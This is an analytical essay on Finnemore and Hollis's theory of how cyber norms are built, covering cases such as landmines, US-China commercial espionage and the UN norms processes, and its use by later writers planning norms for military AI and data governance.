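# Finnemore and Hollis's account of how cyber norms are built, and its use in planning norms for AI

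## What norms are and how they are built

A norm is a shared expectation, within a group, about how actors with a given identity should behave. For example, armies spare the other side's medical staff, researchers who find a security flaw in someone's software report it, and people at a cinema wait their turn. Some of these expectations are also legal requirements, but in each case the members of the group know what the others expect of them and face social consequences if they ignore it.

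In the early 2010s, governments, technology firms and research institutes began proposing cybernorms, which are norms for the use, protection and governance of digital networks. Norms appealed partly because a treaty seemed unattainable. Russia had proposed an arms-control treaty on "information weapons", but Western governments feared that it would not work and that it would be used to justify limits on political speech. Russia and China objected to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime because they thought its demands for cooperation were too intrusive.

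Martha Finnemore, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Duncan Hollis, an international lawyer at Temple University, examined this wave of proposals in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2016). They complained that nearly all the effort had gone into the content of the norms, and they had two projects particularly in mind. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of experts from twenty states, had issued a 2015 report listing things that states should not do to one another's networks in peacetime, such as damaging critical infrastructure. The Tallinn Manual of 2013, written by an independent group of experts with NATO funding, set out how international law applies to cyberwar. In both cases the drafters negotiated what states should do but gave little thought to how states would come to do it.

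Finnemore and Hollis argue that who builds a norm, where and by what means affects its success as much as its wording does, and also affects what it ends up meaning. They do not recommend a particular method or promise that attention to process will produce norms that work, and they write that failure may even be the usual outcome.

### The life cycle of 1998

In an earlier paper, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink (1998) divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people, organisations, firms or states that work to get a group to adopt a norm) persuade a critical mass of states. In the second, the cascade, adoption speeds up as other states imitate the early ones, partly under pressure to conform, partly to gain international legitimacy and partly for their leaders' self-esteem.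 In the third, internalization, actors take the norm for granted and follow it without outside pressure; few people now debate, for example, whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage is also Finnemore and Sikkink's best evidence for the pattern. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls meeting, twenty states had given women the vote, all of them under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic campaign. Twenty was about a third of the states that existed at the time, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip into a cascade before a third of states have accepted them. They find the same proportion in the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which 60 states supported in May 1997. They write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December, but the event was a signing.

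Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure a tentative hypothesis. They concede that nobody has explained why norms tip, and they stress that many norms never reach a tipping point. They also note that some states count for more than others. France and Britain made landmines, so their support for a ban in 1997 mattered more than that of a country that had none. South Africa's support mattered because the country carried moral weight under Nelson Mandela.

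The 2016 article keeps the norm entrepreneurs and the cascade from the 1998 account but loosens much of the rest. It gives no threshold for a cascade, and Finnemore and Hollis say that social science is poor at forecasting cascades. They also present a rival model, from the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz and others, in which norms move in cycles, with each new norm growing out of disputes about an old one. They accept that norms can arise from habit without anyone promoting them, whereas the 1998 account focuses on active promoters. Earlier research mostly followed a single, well-defined norm whose promoters knew what they wanted. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the technology changes quickly, actors' preferences change with it, and a norm on one issue may undercut a norm on another.

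### Four ingredients

Finnemore and Hollis take their definition of a norm from the political scientist Peter Katzenstein and break it into four parts: identity, behavior, propriety and collective expectations. They use the example of responsible disclosure to make a point about collective expectations, but it illustrates all four parts. Software contains flaws that outsiders can exploit, and some of them, called zero-day vulnerabilities, are discovered before defenders have had a chance to prepare. Someone who finds one can keep it for use, sell it on a black market, or report it so that the maker can fix it. The norm is that the finder should report it.

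**Identity** is the group to which the norm applies, here the people and firms that make, run and use software, especially security researchers. Members have to see themselves as part of the group. A researcher who thinks of herself as a security professional will feel that she should follow the norm, but a career criminal will not. Some people fall between the two, such as a hacker who regularly reports flaws but may still sell one for the money.

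**Behavior** is the conduct that the norm requires, forbids or permits. Some norms instead create new actors or institutions, such as the role of systems administrator. Requirements vary in precision, and Finnemore and Hollis borrow three terms from law to describe the differences. A rule fixes the right conduct in advance, a standard leaves it for others to judge afterwards in light of the facts, and a principle only names considerations to weigh. For example, "disclose responsibly" is a standard, while "tell the maker and wait ninety days before publishing" would be a rule.

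**Propriety** is the basis on which conduct is judged right or wrong under a norm. It can be law, political agreement, religion, or professional culture, and many cybernorms have a basis other than law. The obvious basis for disclosure is professional culture, because researchers regard reporting as what a competent and decent colleague does.

**Collective expectations** distinguish a norm from a proposal. Finnemore and Hollis compare norms to money, which buys coffee only because everyone believes it will. A government or a committee of experts can announce a standard of conduct, but the standard is not a norm until the group shares the expectation.

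People can share an expectation without sharing the reasons for it, as Finnemore and Hollis illustrate with vulnerability disclosure. Companies want flaws reported because repairs protect their revenue. Some researchers want the bounties companies pay, and others consider reporting a social duty. States want their own systems secure, and users want privacy. A norm whose followers agree on the conduct but not on the reasons for it is "incompletely theorized," a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Such norms are easier to build than full agreement. They also seem likely to fail when the reasons favor different conduct, though Finnemore and Hollis do not pursue this point. A state that supports disclosure for security has a motive to keep a flaw secret when secrecy serves security better. The FBI, for example, has used a zero-day vulnerability to identify visitors to child-abuse sites.

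Actors can also respond to a norm's expectations with insincere conformity, professing the norm while changing their conduct as little as possible. Finnemore and Hollis think it is a mistake to dismiss this. Their example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments that it had no intention of honouring. Activists could then hold the government to the text, and the group Helsinki Watch, later Human Rights Watch, formed around it.

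Because conduct is an unreliable guide to whether a norm exists, Finnemore and Sikkink look at how actors justify what they do. When the United States explained at length why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had no need to explain.

### Norms and law

Finnemore and Hollis see creating norms as a large part of what lawmakers are trying to do. They therefore think it misleading to present cybernorms as a voluntary, non-binding and quicker alternative to law, as advocates often do. People tend to regard law as legitimate, so a statute or treaty can lead them to expect compliance even where enforcement is weak. Those who already have a norm often want it in a treaty, as the landmine campaigners did, because states treat treaty promises as more credible than other kinds.

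Laws and norms can each exist without the other. Many users ignore the law on copying music and films because they do not share the expectations behind it. Programmers hold strong views on what makes good software, and hardly any of those views have legal standing. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, a short restatement written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2017, Finnemore warns that writing a belief into a treaty does not prove that the parties hold it. Saudi Arabia, for example, is a party to the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women.

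She also separates norms from principles more sharply than the 2016 article does. A norm ties particular actors to particular conduct, while a principle such as "Information ought to be free" states a goal and leaves open who must do what. Negotiators often find principles easier to agree on for this reason, but they get less from them because nobody in particular is answerable when nothing happens.

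### From habit or campaign to a platform

Some norms arise from habit, without anyone proposing them. Strangers who spend a week in the same conference room will be speaking of Jane's seat and Joe's seat by Friday, though nobody assigned any. Network engineers similarly settled on one protocol for managing devices through repeated use, although others did the job with fewer security holes. Governments know that people come to expect a practice that goes unchallenged. Finnemore and Hollis read the US indictment of five members of the Chinese army in May 2014, for hacking American companies, as an attempt to stop commercial espionage from becoming normal. They see a similar motive in the US government's silence about Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, since claiming the attack would set a precedent for attacks on the United States.

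However, norm entrepreneurs promote most of the norms that matter for regulation. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. Transparency International promoted norms against corruption, and Microsoft has campaigned for cybernorms.

The entrepreneur's first job is framing, which means describing a problem in a way that suggests who should do what about it. The zero-day problem, for example, can be described in several ways, each of which makes a different group responsible. If the problem is careless programming, software firms should test more before release. If it is secrecy among those who find flaws, researchers should disclose them. If it is slow warning, internet providers should notify affected users, and if it is the black market, the police should go after the traders.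 Frames are hard to dislodge once people have adopted them, so whoever frames an issue first has an advantage, and a latecomer must improve on the first proposal as well as on the status quo.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines is the standard example of successful framing. At the start of the 1990s, armies saw anti-personnel mines as ordinary defensive equipment. The campaigners redescribed them as a violation of the laws of war and of human rights, because nobody aims a mine, it can kill a child as easily as a soldier, and it goes on killing for years after the fighting ends. They circulated photographs of maimed civilians, and the involvement of Diana, Princess of Wales, helped the message reach people well beyond the lawyers who had first taken an interest. Canada took up the cause among governments, which led to the Ottawa Convention. The norm spread even though the United States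 did not join the convention.

In her Carnegie paper, Finnemore attributes part of the success to the messengers, since nobody suspected civil society groups and Canada of pursuing a geopolitical agenda. Scholars also selected this case because it succeeded, so it shows that reframing a weapon can influence states, but not how often the same effort fails.

Entrepreneurs need a base from which to promote a norm. They can build an organisation for the purpose, as Dunant did, or they can use grafting, which means attaching the new norm to an existing institution or body of rules. The United States and its allies used the GGE to advance peacetime norms for states, although the UN had set the group up at Russia's request. The UN setting gave the resulting documents a legitimacy that a private conference could not have given them. But the host institution also shapes the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink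 cite the World Bank, where norms about poverty and basic needs met resistance from the many economists on the staff, who could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

### Three tools, and how they can work against each other

Entrepreneurs have three kinds of tool for getting a norm adopted. One is **incentives**, which are rewards and threats such as trade preferences, arms deals, sanctions, consumer boycotts, and fines like those in the European Union's data-protection law. Incentives favour the strong. The conformity they produce may last only as long as the reward or threat, though it can also become routine. Finnemore and Hollis still count it as conformity to a norm even when the incentive is the only reason for it, as when people wear neckties only because their job requires it.

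**Persuasion** works through information and argument. Facts seldom settle a matter without interpretation, so persuaders rely on framing and linking (tying a proposed norm to a concern people already take seriously). For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology linked adoption of its voluntary cybersecurity framework to national and economic security when promoting the framework to operators of power grids and similar systems.

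**Socialization** is conformity that comes from wanting to belong to a group or be well regarded in it. The content of the norm may hardly matter. For example, a government may set up a military cyberforce because respected governments have one. Promoters exploit this desire by calling a norm "best practice" and signing up a few prestigious adopters first. They can also offer technical help to newcomers or write the norm into professional training. Harsher methods include naming and shaming, and holding actors to their public statements until being called hypocrites is worse for them than complying.

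A promoter can use all three at once, and sometimes they reinforce one another. But Finnemore and Hollis warn that incentives can crowd out socialization, citing an experiment on parents. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and if a parent was late a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of ten shekels per child (about $2.70) for delays of ten minutes or more, and the other four did not. The fine was small next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, though a babysitter at the time earned only 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

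In the six centres that introduced the fine, late pickups rose from an average of 8 per centre per week before the fine to about 16 while it applied. In the four weeks after the fine ended, the average was nearly 19. In the four comparison centres, it fell from 10 to about 8, which the researchers attributed to chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is about information. The contract with the centres did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that something serious, perhaps expulsion of the child, would follow if they were late too often. They learned from the fine that the management was mild and that ten shekels was the worst they faced, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The second is about norms. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness not to be abused, but the fine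 turned it into a service with a price, and they continued to see it that way even when the price fell to zero. A related experiment gives the second explanation some support: people who were promised a tiny payment for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who heard no mention of payment.

Finnemore and Hollis report only the second reading, and their use of the experiment depends on it. If the first is right, the fine displaced a vague fear rather than a social obligation, and the experiment is weak evidence about socialization. Even on the second reading, it warns only against small, explicit penalties for conduct that people had been restraining for other reasons. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Applying the result to governments also requires assuming that they respond as parents do. Finnemore and Hollis defend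 this assumption by arguing that incentives and social pressure affect states through the people who represent them. That is reasonable up to a point, but officials, unlike the parents in Haifa, are also constrained by ministries and budgets.

### "The process is the product"

Finnemore and Hollis argue, under a heading that calls the process the product, that a norm keeps developing after people have internalized it. To follow a norm, people must decide what it requires in the case at hand, and each decision, including a decision to ignore the norm, shapes what the group expects next time. For example, under the norm of responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser and one who finds a flaw in a pacemaker must each work out what "responsibly" requires. If their colleagues approve of what they do, it becomes part of the word's meaning. That meaning changes faster when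 technology changes quickly, because new cases arise more often.

Finnemore and Hollis combine two claims. The first is that the forum and the participants influence what a norm requires and who accepts it, as the World Bank's economists did. This causal claim needs evidence in each case, and practical advice to norm entrepreneurs depends on it. The second is that no text can fully state a norm if the norm consists of shared expectations and every application changes them. On this view, the GGE's list and the Tallinn Manual can only be early contributions to a longer argument. This claim follows almost directly from the definition of a norm.

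Even old, settled norms can change. For much of history, a victorious state could keep the land it conquered. Over the twentieth century, states stopped recognising such gains. Finnemore, writing in 2017, thought that events in Crimea might have started to change that norm again.

The same openness also gives opponents a chance to block a norm. Gatekeepers, actors who can decide which proposals go forward, can stop a norm before public argument begins. For example, UNICEF decided not to prioritize protecting children born of wartime rape. Reform of the body that manages the internet's central directory of names and addresses did not go ahead until the United States agreed.

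A proposal that gets a hearing may provoke an opposing campaign. When activists at the United Nations sought to ban the illicit trade in small arms, gun-rights groups organised against them and stripped the initiative of its substance, leaving what the political scientist Clifford Bob calls a "zombie policy". Such contests may not produce a winner. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 set privacy advocates against security agencies, and three years later Finnemore and Hollis described the fight as ongoing.

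Norm capture occurs when other actors take over a proposed norm and change its meaning, and the altered version spreads and becomes habitual. Finnemore and Hollis's example is milder than the term suggests. Dunant's followers in humanitarian relief held that aid should stay out of politics, but a rival school now holds that it should help transform the politics of the countries that receive it.

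## The choices open to norm promoters, and what became of the cyber norms

In the last part of their article, Finnemore and Hollis describe the decisions a norm entrepreneur has to make and the drawbacks of each option. The first decision is which problem to address. For example, an entrepreneur worried about an attack on a power grid can treat it as a question of military conduct and seek limits on what armed forces may target, or as a question of weak defences and seek better security from the companies that run the grid. Pursuing both may reach more of the people who could help, but each group may also wait for the other to act.

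Linking a norm to several larger concerns is risky too. Supporters of encryption used to argue that it served privacy, commerce and national security. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in 2015, some officials began describing encrypted messages as a security threat, and the link to national security started to work against the norm.

### Two states, a club or the whole world

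An agreement between two governments is the easiest to reach, because each has only one other party to understand. If both are prestigious, others may copy them. But outsiders may resent being excluded or may not share the concern behind the deal. In 2015, for example, Russia and China agreed to cooperate against technology that destabilises society. Finnemore and Hollis trace this partly to both governments' worries about regime stability, which most Western states do not share. A norm that spreads through a series of two-party deals may also differ from what the same states would accept as a group. Developing countries signed thousands of investment treaties that promised foreigners "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation for expropriation, while at the UN they opposed that standard collectively.

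A club of like-minded states can agree on more demanding norms, and it may grow. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had 49 parties by August 2016, including Australia, Canada and Japan. But rival clubs may adopt incompatible norms. The Freedom Online Coalition promotes free expression on the internet, while the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes Russia and China, promotes limits on subversive political speech. A worldwide norm avoids this, and may be the only option for some purposes, such as protecting the internet's address system. However, worldwide agreement takes years and tends to require only what the least willing participant will accept.

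### An old institution or a new one

The main example of grafting in this part of the article is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. In 2013 its members extended the controls to software for breaking into computers and to systems for monitoring internet traffic. The promoters of the new controls did not have to found a new body, and they could draw on Wassenaar's reputation. But Wassenaar came out of Cold War security politics, and only states belong to it. Finnemore and Hollis think the new controls therefore favoured security over research and commercial development, and that including civil society would have led to a different view of surveillance and privacy. They suggest this may explain the growing resistance to the controls, especially in the United States.

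Security researchers complained that the controls also covered the tools and information they needed to find and fix flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. This supports the claim that a host institution shapes a norm, although a new body with the same members might have made the same mistake.

A new institution can have members and procedures that suit the problem, but creating one takes time, money and political will. So many conferences on cyber norms sprang up that the chair of one called 2014 "the year of infinite meetings". Finnemore and Hollis feared that participants would tire and poorer governments would be unable to keep up.

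Hollis later took a more relaxed view. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, drew on an October 2019 workshop of about three dozen officials, executives and academics. The participants saw advantages in having many separate processes, since one could stall without stopping the others and each could borrow from the rest. For example, a commission of independent experts proposed that nobody should attack the "public core" of the internet, and the Paris Call, a declaration that France launched in 2018 with Microsoft's support, took up the idea. By January 2020 the Paris Call had more than 1,000 signatories, including 76 countries, but not the United States, China, Russia or India. Some participants thought the United States would have been more likely to join if it had had a say in the drafting. It joined in 2021. The study concedes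 that many states in the Global South cannot afford this kind of diplomacy, so the earlier worry about exclusion remains.

### Treaty or political commitment

Treaties are credible partly because they are hard to conclude. A government that has spent years negotiating a treaty and then got it through its own parliament has shown that it means to comply. This difficulty also makes treaties slow to agree and amend. A political commitment, an agreement that is not legally binding, usually needs no domestic approval. Companies can join it, and the parties can revise it easily or even keep it secret. But other governments have less reason to rely on it, and keeping it secret prevents the norm from spreading.

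The international lawyer Kubo Mačák, in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), objected to the general preference for norms over law. He argued that states had shown little interest in new treaties, avoided saying how existing law applied to cyber operations, and retreated into vaguer talk of norms. Private bodies such as Microsoft and the group behind the Tallinn Manual had filled the gap. Mačák wanted states to resume making law, and he pointed to Antarctica and nuclear safety, where non-binding standards had prepared the way for treaties.

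Finnemore and Hollis could accept much of this. They count law among the possible bases of a norm, and they suggest a similar sequence, in which willing states start with a political commitment and turn it into law later. They differ from Mačák mainly in how much law they think states are ready to make. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, so binding agreement is possible. But the convention covers cooperation against criminals and does not limit what states do to one another's networks. By October 2026, only 37 states had published positions on how international law applies to such conduct, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Mačák was right that states were leaving the law unclear, but they might not have made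 it clearer if people had talked less about norms. Some governments prefer to keep their options open, and others lack the lawyers to work out a position.

### Lip service or agreement without shared reasons

Every norm entrepreneur would like the group to fully internalize a norm, especially where violators can hide, because people who believe in a norm follow it even when nobody is watching. When the group's members want different things, the entrepreneur may have to settle for an incompletely theorized norm or for insincere conformity.

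Finnemore and Hollis argue that insincere conformity can sometimes serve the entrepreneur better than an incompletely theorized norm, even though everyone at least intends to follow the latter. People who accept a norm for different reasons keep trying to bend its meaning towards their own goals, so they may quarrel over it indefinitely. An insincere adopter who attacked the norm openly would lose the benefits of appearing to accept it. The adopter therefore leaves its wording unchallenged, and over the years may develop goals closer to the norm. But Finnemore and Hollis add that an adopter who resents the pressure may drop the norm at the first opportunity, and that others may meanwhile learn that hypocrisy is normal.

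The argument depends on the adopter continuing to value the appearance of compliance, and on whether anyone can detect cheating. A state that can spy undetected keeps the benefits of its promise without honoring it, and faces no pressure to change.

### The norm against commercial espionage

The agreement between the United States and China on commercial espionage is the best test of this argument. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers. China rejected the charges and cited Snowden's documents, which described American spying on the Chinese firm Huawei. The US government distinguished between spying for national security, which it regarded as normal, and stealing a company's secrets to help that company's competitors.

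In September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Finnemore and Hollis note that the threat of American sanctions against particular Chinese officials may explain why China agreed. Britain and Germany soon opened their own talks with China, and in November the G20 leaders endorsed the norm. Finnemore and Hollis suggested that a cascade might be under way. Endorsements had certainly come quickly, but a government that did not steal trade secrets anyway gave up little by endorsing the norm, so the number of endorsements mattered less than what China did.

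In 2016 the evidence on that was mixed. Some reports described a drop in Chinese commercial hacking, but the head of US intelligence said that China was still spying successfully on American targets. Finnemore and Hollis were also encouraged by China's arrest of people it blamed for breaking into the US Office of Personnel Management. The arrests are weak evidence, because the hackers took government employees' records, and the norm does not cover spying on governments.

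The security firm FireEye published the best-known count in June 2016. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and found that they were breaking into more than 60 networks a month in early 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. Most of the fall came before the agreement, and FireEye dated the change to the middle of 2014. That timing fits the indictment better than the agreement, but Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, and FireEye thought both had played a part. The firm could count only the intrusions it detected, and it described the remaining hackers as more focused, so some of the apparent decline may have been better concealment.

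The accusations then resumed. In December 2018 the United States indicted two men, saying they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. American officials said China had broken its 2015 promise, and Britain said the hacking violated China's commitments to Britain and the G20. In July 2021 the United States announced charges against four more people, three of whom it described as officers of the same ministry, over a hacking campaign it dated from 2011 to 2018. China denied the accusations.

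This record supports half of the argument for insincere conformity. China denied stealing trade secrets rather than claiming a right to steal them, so the dispute was about facts and the norm's wording survived. The promise also gave other governments a standard to cite, much as the Helsinki Accords did for Soviet dissidents. The other half, that goals gradually shift, has little support. Three years after the agreement, the United States and its allies were describing large-scale theft, and the earlier fall in intrusions had causes other than a change of belief. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, which gave China less reason to care about its standing in Washington. The espionage norm also had no domestic constituency in China comparable to the dissidents who kept up pressure inside the Soviet bloc.

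### Eleven norms at the United Nations

The longer history of the UN norms began in 1998, when Russia put the subject on the agenda. The first Group of Governmental Experts met in 2004, and by 2013 its successors had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms. For instance, states should not harm one another's computer emergency teams and should help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. The G20, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations endorsed the list.

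In 2017 the next group failed to agree on a report. Ruhl and colleagues give several reasons. The group had grown from twenty members to twenty-five, and relations among the great powers had worsened. The members also disagreed about the laws of war, self-defence and lawful countermeasures. Cuba and Russia, in particular, opposed the idea that a state could answer a cyberattack by other means.

The United States then proposed another expert group, and Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member. The General Assembly approved both, and in 2021 both produced reports by consensus. A second open working group met eleven times between 2021 and 2025. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a chapter in UNIDIR's history of the second group, reports that 77 states spoke at the first session and 88 at the last, with a marked increase among African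 states. The chapter gives much of the credit for the group's consensus to the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, who introduced difficult proposals in small steps and sent delegations questions to prepare before each session.

The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), adopted by the working group on 11 July 2025, reaffirms the same eleven norms. It says states could develop more, but the list had not grown after ten years of negotiation. The group's more tangible results were a worldwide directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident and an agreement to set up a permanent body. In *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, describes the report as "significantly watered down". Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, calls the consensus a breakthrough but finds the report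 weak on putting the norms into practice.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli attribute the modest result partly to wars and other crises and partly to governments' caution about sovereignty. They also describe a recurring dispute over whether to write new norms or carry out the existing ones. Ruhl and colleagues anticipated this dispute in 2020, writing that the United States and its allies wanted the open working group to spread the existing norms and that Russia might prefer to revise them. Finnemore and Hollis would expect such a dispute over an incompletely theorized norm, because states that had agreed on a text for different reasons were still competing over its meaning.

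Finnemore and Hollis had already noticed one such contest in 2016. The United States had persuaded the expert group to hold states responsible for hackers who act on their behalf. Russia, and perhaps China, wanted to shift the emphasis to the accusers and require them to make such allegations "responsibly". If this effort succeeded, a norm against using proxies would become a norm against blaming governments for them, which is a stronger form of norm capture than the humanitarian example.

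The permanent body, called the Global Mechanism, held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the proceedings. One of the body's two thematic groups, led by Australia and Egypt, covers new threats to critical infrastructure. The other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, covers the skills and institutions that states need to protect it. Nicaragua and Venezuela objected that the chair had appointed the groups' leaders without a vote or explicit consensus. Some states had also objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, which critics thought cut the talks off from useful expertise. Other states replied that the rules allowed such objections and that they helped keep the discussions from becoming political.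 The regular meetings of a permanent body allow promoters to press for compliance and reluctant governments to obstruct.

States have agreed on texts and procedures, but the evidence about their conduct is thinner and less encouraging. Within months of the 2015 report, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. The attack was widely attributed to Russia, whose expert had joined the consensus against damaging critical infrastructure. In the 2025 report, states express "serious concern" about an increase in malicious activity against such infrastructure. Criminals account for some of that activity, so the increase does not measure how well states are complying. Ruhl and colleagues found that states seemed to respect some norms, such as not tampering with financial data, but that the norm on critical infrastructure looked more tenuous. Their evidence was limited because governments keep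 their operations secret.

### Does geopolitics override the norms?

A sceptic could say that the process was never going to matter much. In *Geopolitics Keeps Overruling Cyber Norms, So What's the Alternative?* (2022), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that norms are hard to uphold once they touch a state's core interests. It says that cyber operations are now part of ordinary geopolitical conflict, which limits how much norms can change behaviour. It acknowledges that negotiating norms helps governments understand one another, and advises them to accept the limits and adapt.

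Finnemore and Hollis accept that efforts to build norms may usually fail. Ruhl and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that powerful states find cyber operations useful and gain little from restraint, and that governments have called out violations only in a few of the worst cases and have imposed real penalties even less often. But they point out that a coalition can build a norm without the great powers and still influence them. The United States did not join the landmine treaty, but for a time its policy was not to use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

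The geopolitical argument accounts well for the attacks on Ukraine. It explains less well why states would leave financial data alone, unless one adds the reasonable point that they all depend on the same banking system. This suggests that interests vary from one norm to another. A promoter can therefore look for conduct that rivals would prefer to avoid anyway, and can try to attach heavier consequences to violations. Landmines are an imperfect comparison, though, because armies had substitutes for them, and a government may see no substitute for access to an enemy's networks.

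### How much guidance is left

Failure is likely, and nobody can say which choices avoid it, so a norm entrepreneur may wonder how useful the account is. Finnemore and Hollis want promoters to choose more carefully and hope to prepare the ground for research on which strategies work. They also advise promoters to keep revisiting their choices, since success or failure with one norm changes what is possible for the next. The account helps promoters avoid unexamined decisions, such as taking a norm to Wassenaar because Wassenaar already exists. It does not help much when two options are closely matched and it lists the drawbacks of both.

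The 2020 Carnegie study makes more concrete recommendations. Researchers should compare particular norms with what states actually do, and keep a shared database of who takes part in each process and what it produces. They should also list possible rewards for adopting norms and consequences for breaking them. Finally, the study recommends pressing the great powers to use their power responsibly, though it barely explains why they would listen.

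Measurement is the most useful of these proposals, because the theory fits almost any outcome. If China stops stealing trade secrets, the norm is taking hold. If China steals them and denies it, that is insincere conformity, which may later become sincere. If it renounces the promise, the theory already allows that norms can fail. Promoters could make the theory testable by stating at the outset what change in conduct they expect and by when. For the espionage norm, they could have predicted that commercial intrusions would stay low for five years, even during a quarrel with Washington. The accusations of 2018 would then have counted against that prediction.

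## How writers on AI governance have used the account

Writers on AI governance draw most clearly on the 1998 life cycle. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, summarise its three stages and use them to plan norms for military AI. They add that how fast a norm matures depends on its context, the identity it appeals to, and the behaviour and expectations that go with it. These factors resemble the four ingredients in the 2016 article, but Sweijs and Romansky give no source for them.

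In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) treat two decades of cyber diplomacy as a model for AI and ask when to adapt an existing framework and when to create a new one. Finnemore and Hollis asked the same question about cybernorms, but the notes to Rice and Lindsey Curtet's chapter on cyber policy cite neither the 2016 article nor the 1998 one. In *Rebooting the global consensus*, data governance researchers de Souza and Taylor (2025) apply the idea of norm entrepreneurship to civil society groups.

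Two proposals from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues suggested that AI developers adopt new norms on releasing models, as one defence against automated propaganda. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Jonas Tallberg and colleagues proposed research on norm entrepreneurship in AI.

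### Three conditions for military AI

Sweijs and Romansky work at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and Sweijs also advises the secretariat of a commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry set up. They compared thirteen sets of AI principles, seven of them military, and argue that three conditions help a norm spread.

**Adoptability** is the extent to which the key states can accept a norm, given their interests and values. A government will consider the military advantage it would give up and which allies and rivals have signed. **Verifiability** is whether anyone can establish that states are complying, through formal inspections or looser monitoring by outsiders. **Enforceability** is whether anyone can get states to comply, for example through export controls, public condemnation or limits coded into a weapon. Sweijs and Romansky credit these conditions to the 1998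 article, but the conditions are not part of the life cycle.

Compliance with norms for military AI is hard to verify. A weapon that uses AI can look like one that does not, and its owner can switch the AI off for an inspection or install new software afterwards. When Israel used the targeting tools Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza, outsiders could not tell how far the software had determined the choice of targets. Sweijs and Romansky think such obstacles could be overcome, and point to an exercise in which Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon.

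They also use the conditions to rate particular norms. They judge that norms against bias and harm are comparatively easy to adopt and should be easy to verify once states define them better. A requirement that humans be able to override or shut down a system is easier to verify than to adopt or enforce. However, Sweijs and Romansky complain that the existing principles on bias mix human rights, diversity and equity, and seldom define what counts as harm. States may accept these principles because they are vague, which fits Finnemore's point that principles are easier to agree on than norms. A high rating for ease of adoption may therefore mean only that states have agreed to very little.

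The conditions also seem to matter more for compliance than for spread. The G20 endorsed the norm against commercial espionage within two months, although cheating was hard to detect. Weak verification may even have made the norm easier to endorse. Finnemore and Hollis put less weight on verification because they hope actors will internalize norms. That hope is a weak basis for planning when the conduct could win a war, so promoters of military norms have good reason to care about inspection.

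Sweijs and Romansky recommend that states first settle their values and red lines, then move from general concepts to technical and operational detail. They want norms to cover every stage from the production of AI systems to their use in battle, which would include chip makers and software companies as well as soldiers. Finnemore and Hollis saw a risk in addressing several groups at once, because each may wait for the others to act, and this proposal carries the same risk.

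### Norm builders outside government

Earlier in their project, de Souza and Taylor looked to how states outlaw unacceptable conduct. According to Connected by Data's *Robust norms* (2023), they wanted "global red lines" for data. These would cover illegitimate methods, such as those of the spyware Pegasus and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and harmful results, such as mistreatment of people by automated government systems.

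By 2025 De Souza and Taylor had turned to a norm that civil society organisations were already building, "nothing about us without us". It holds that people represented in a dataset have the right to permit or refuse its use, through democratic forms of representation. Its supporters reject the widespread view of data as a commodity and base the norm on data's connection to people's bodies, land, communities and labour. De Souza and Taylor argue that this work is comparable in scale and scope to norm-making by states. They think scholars overlook it because the concepts scholars use don't recognise civil society as a maker of norms.

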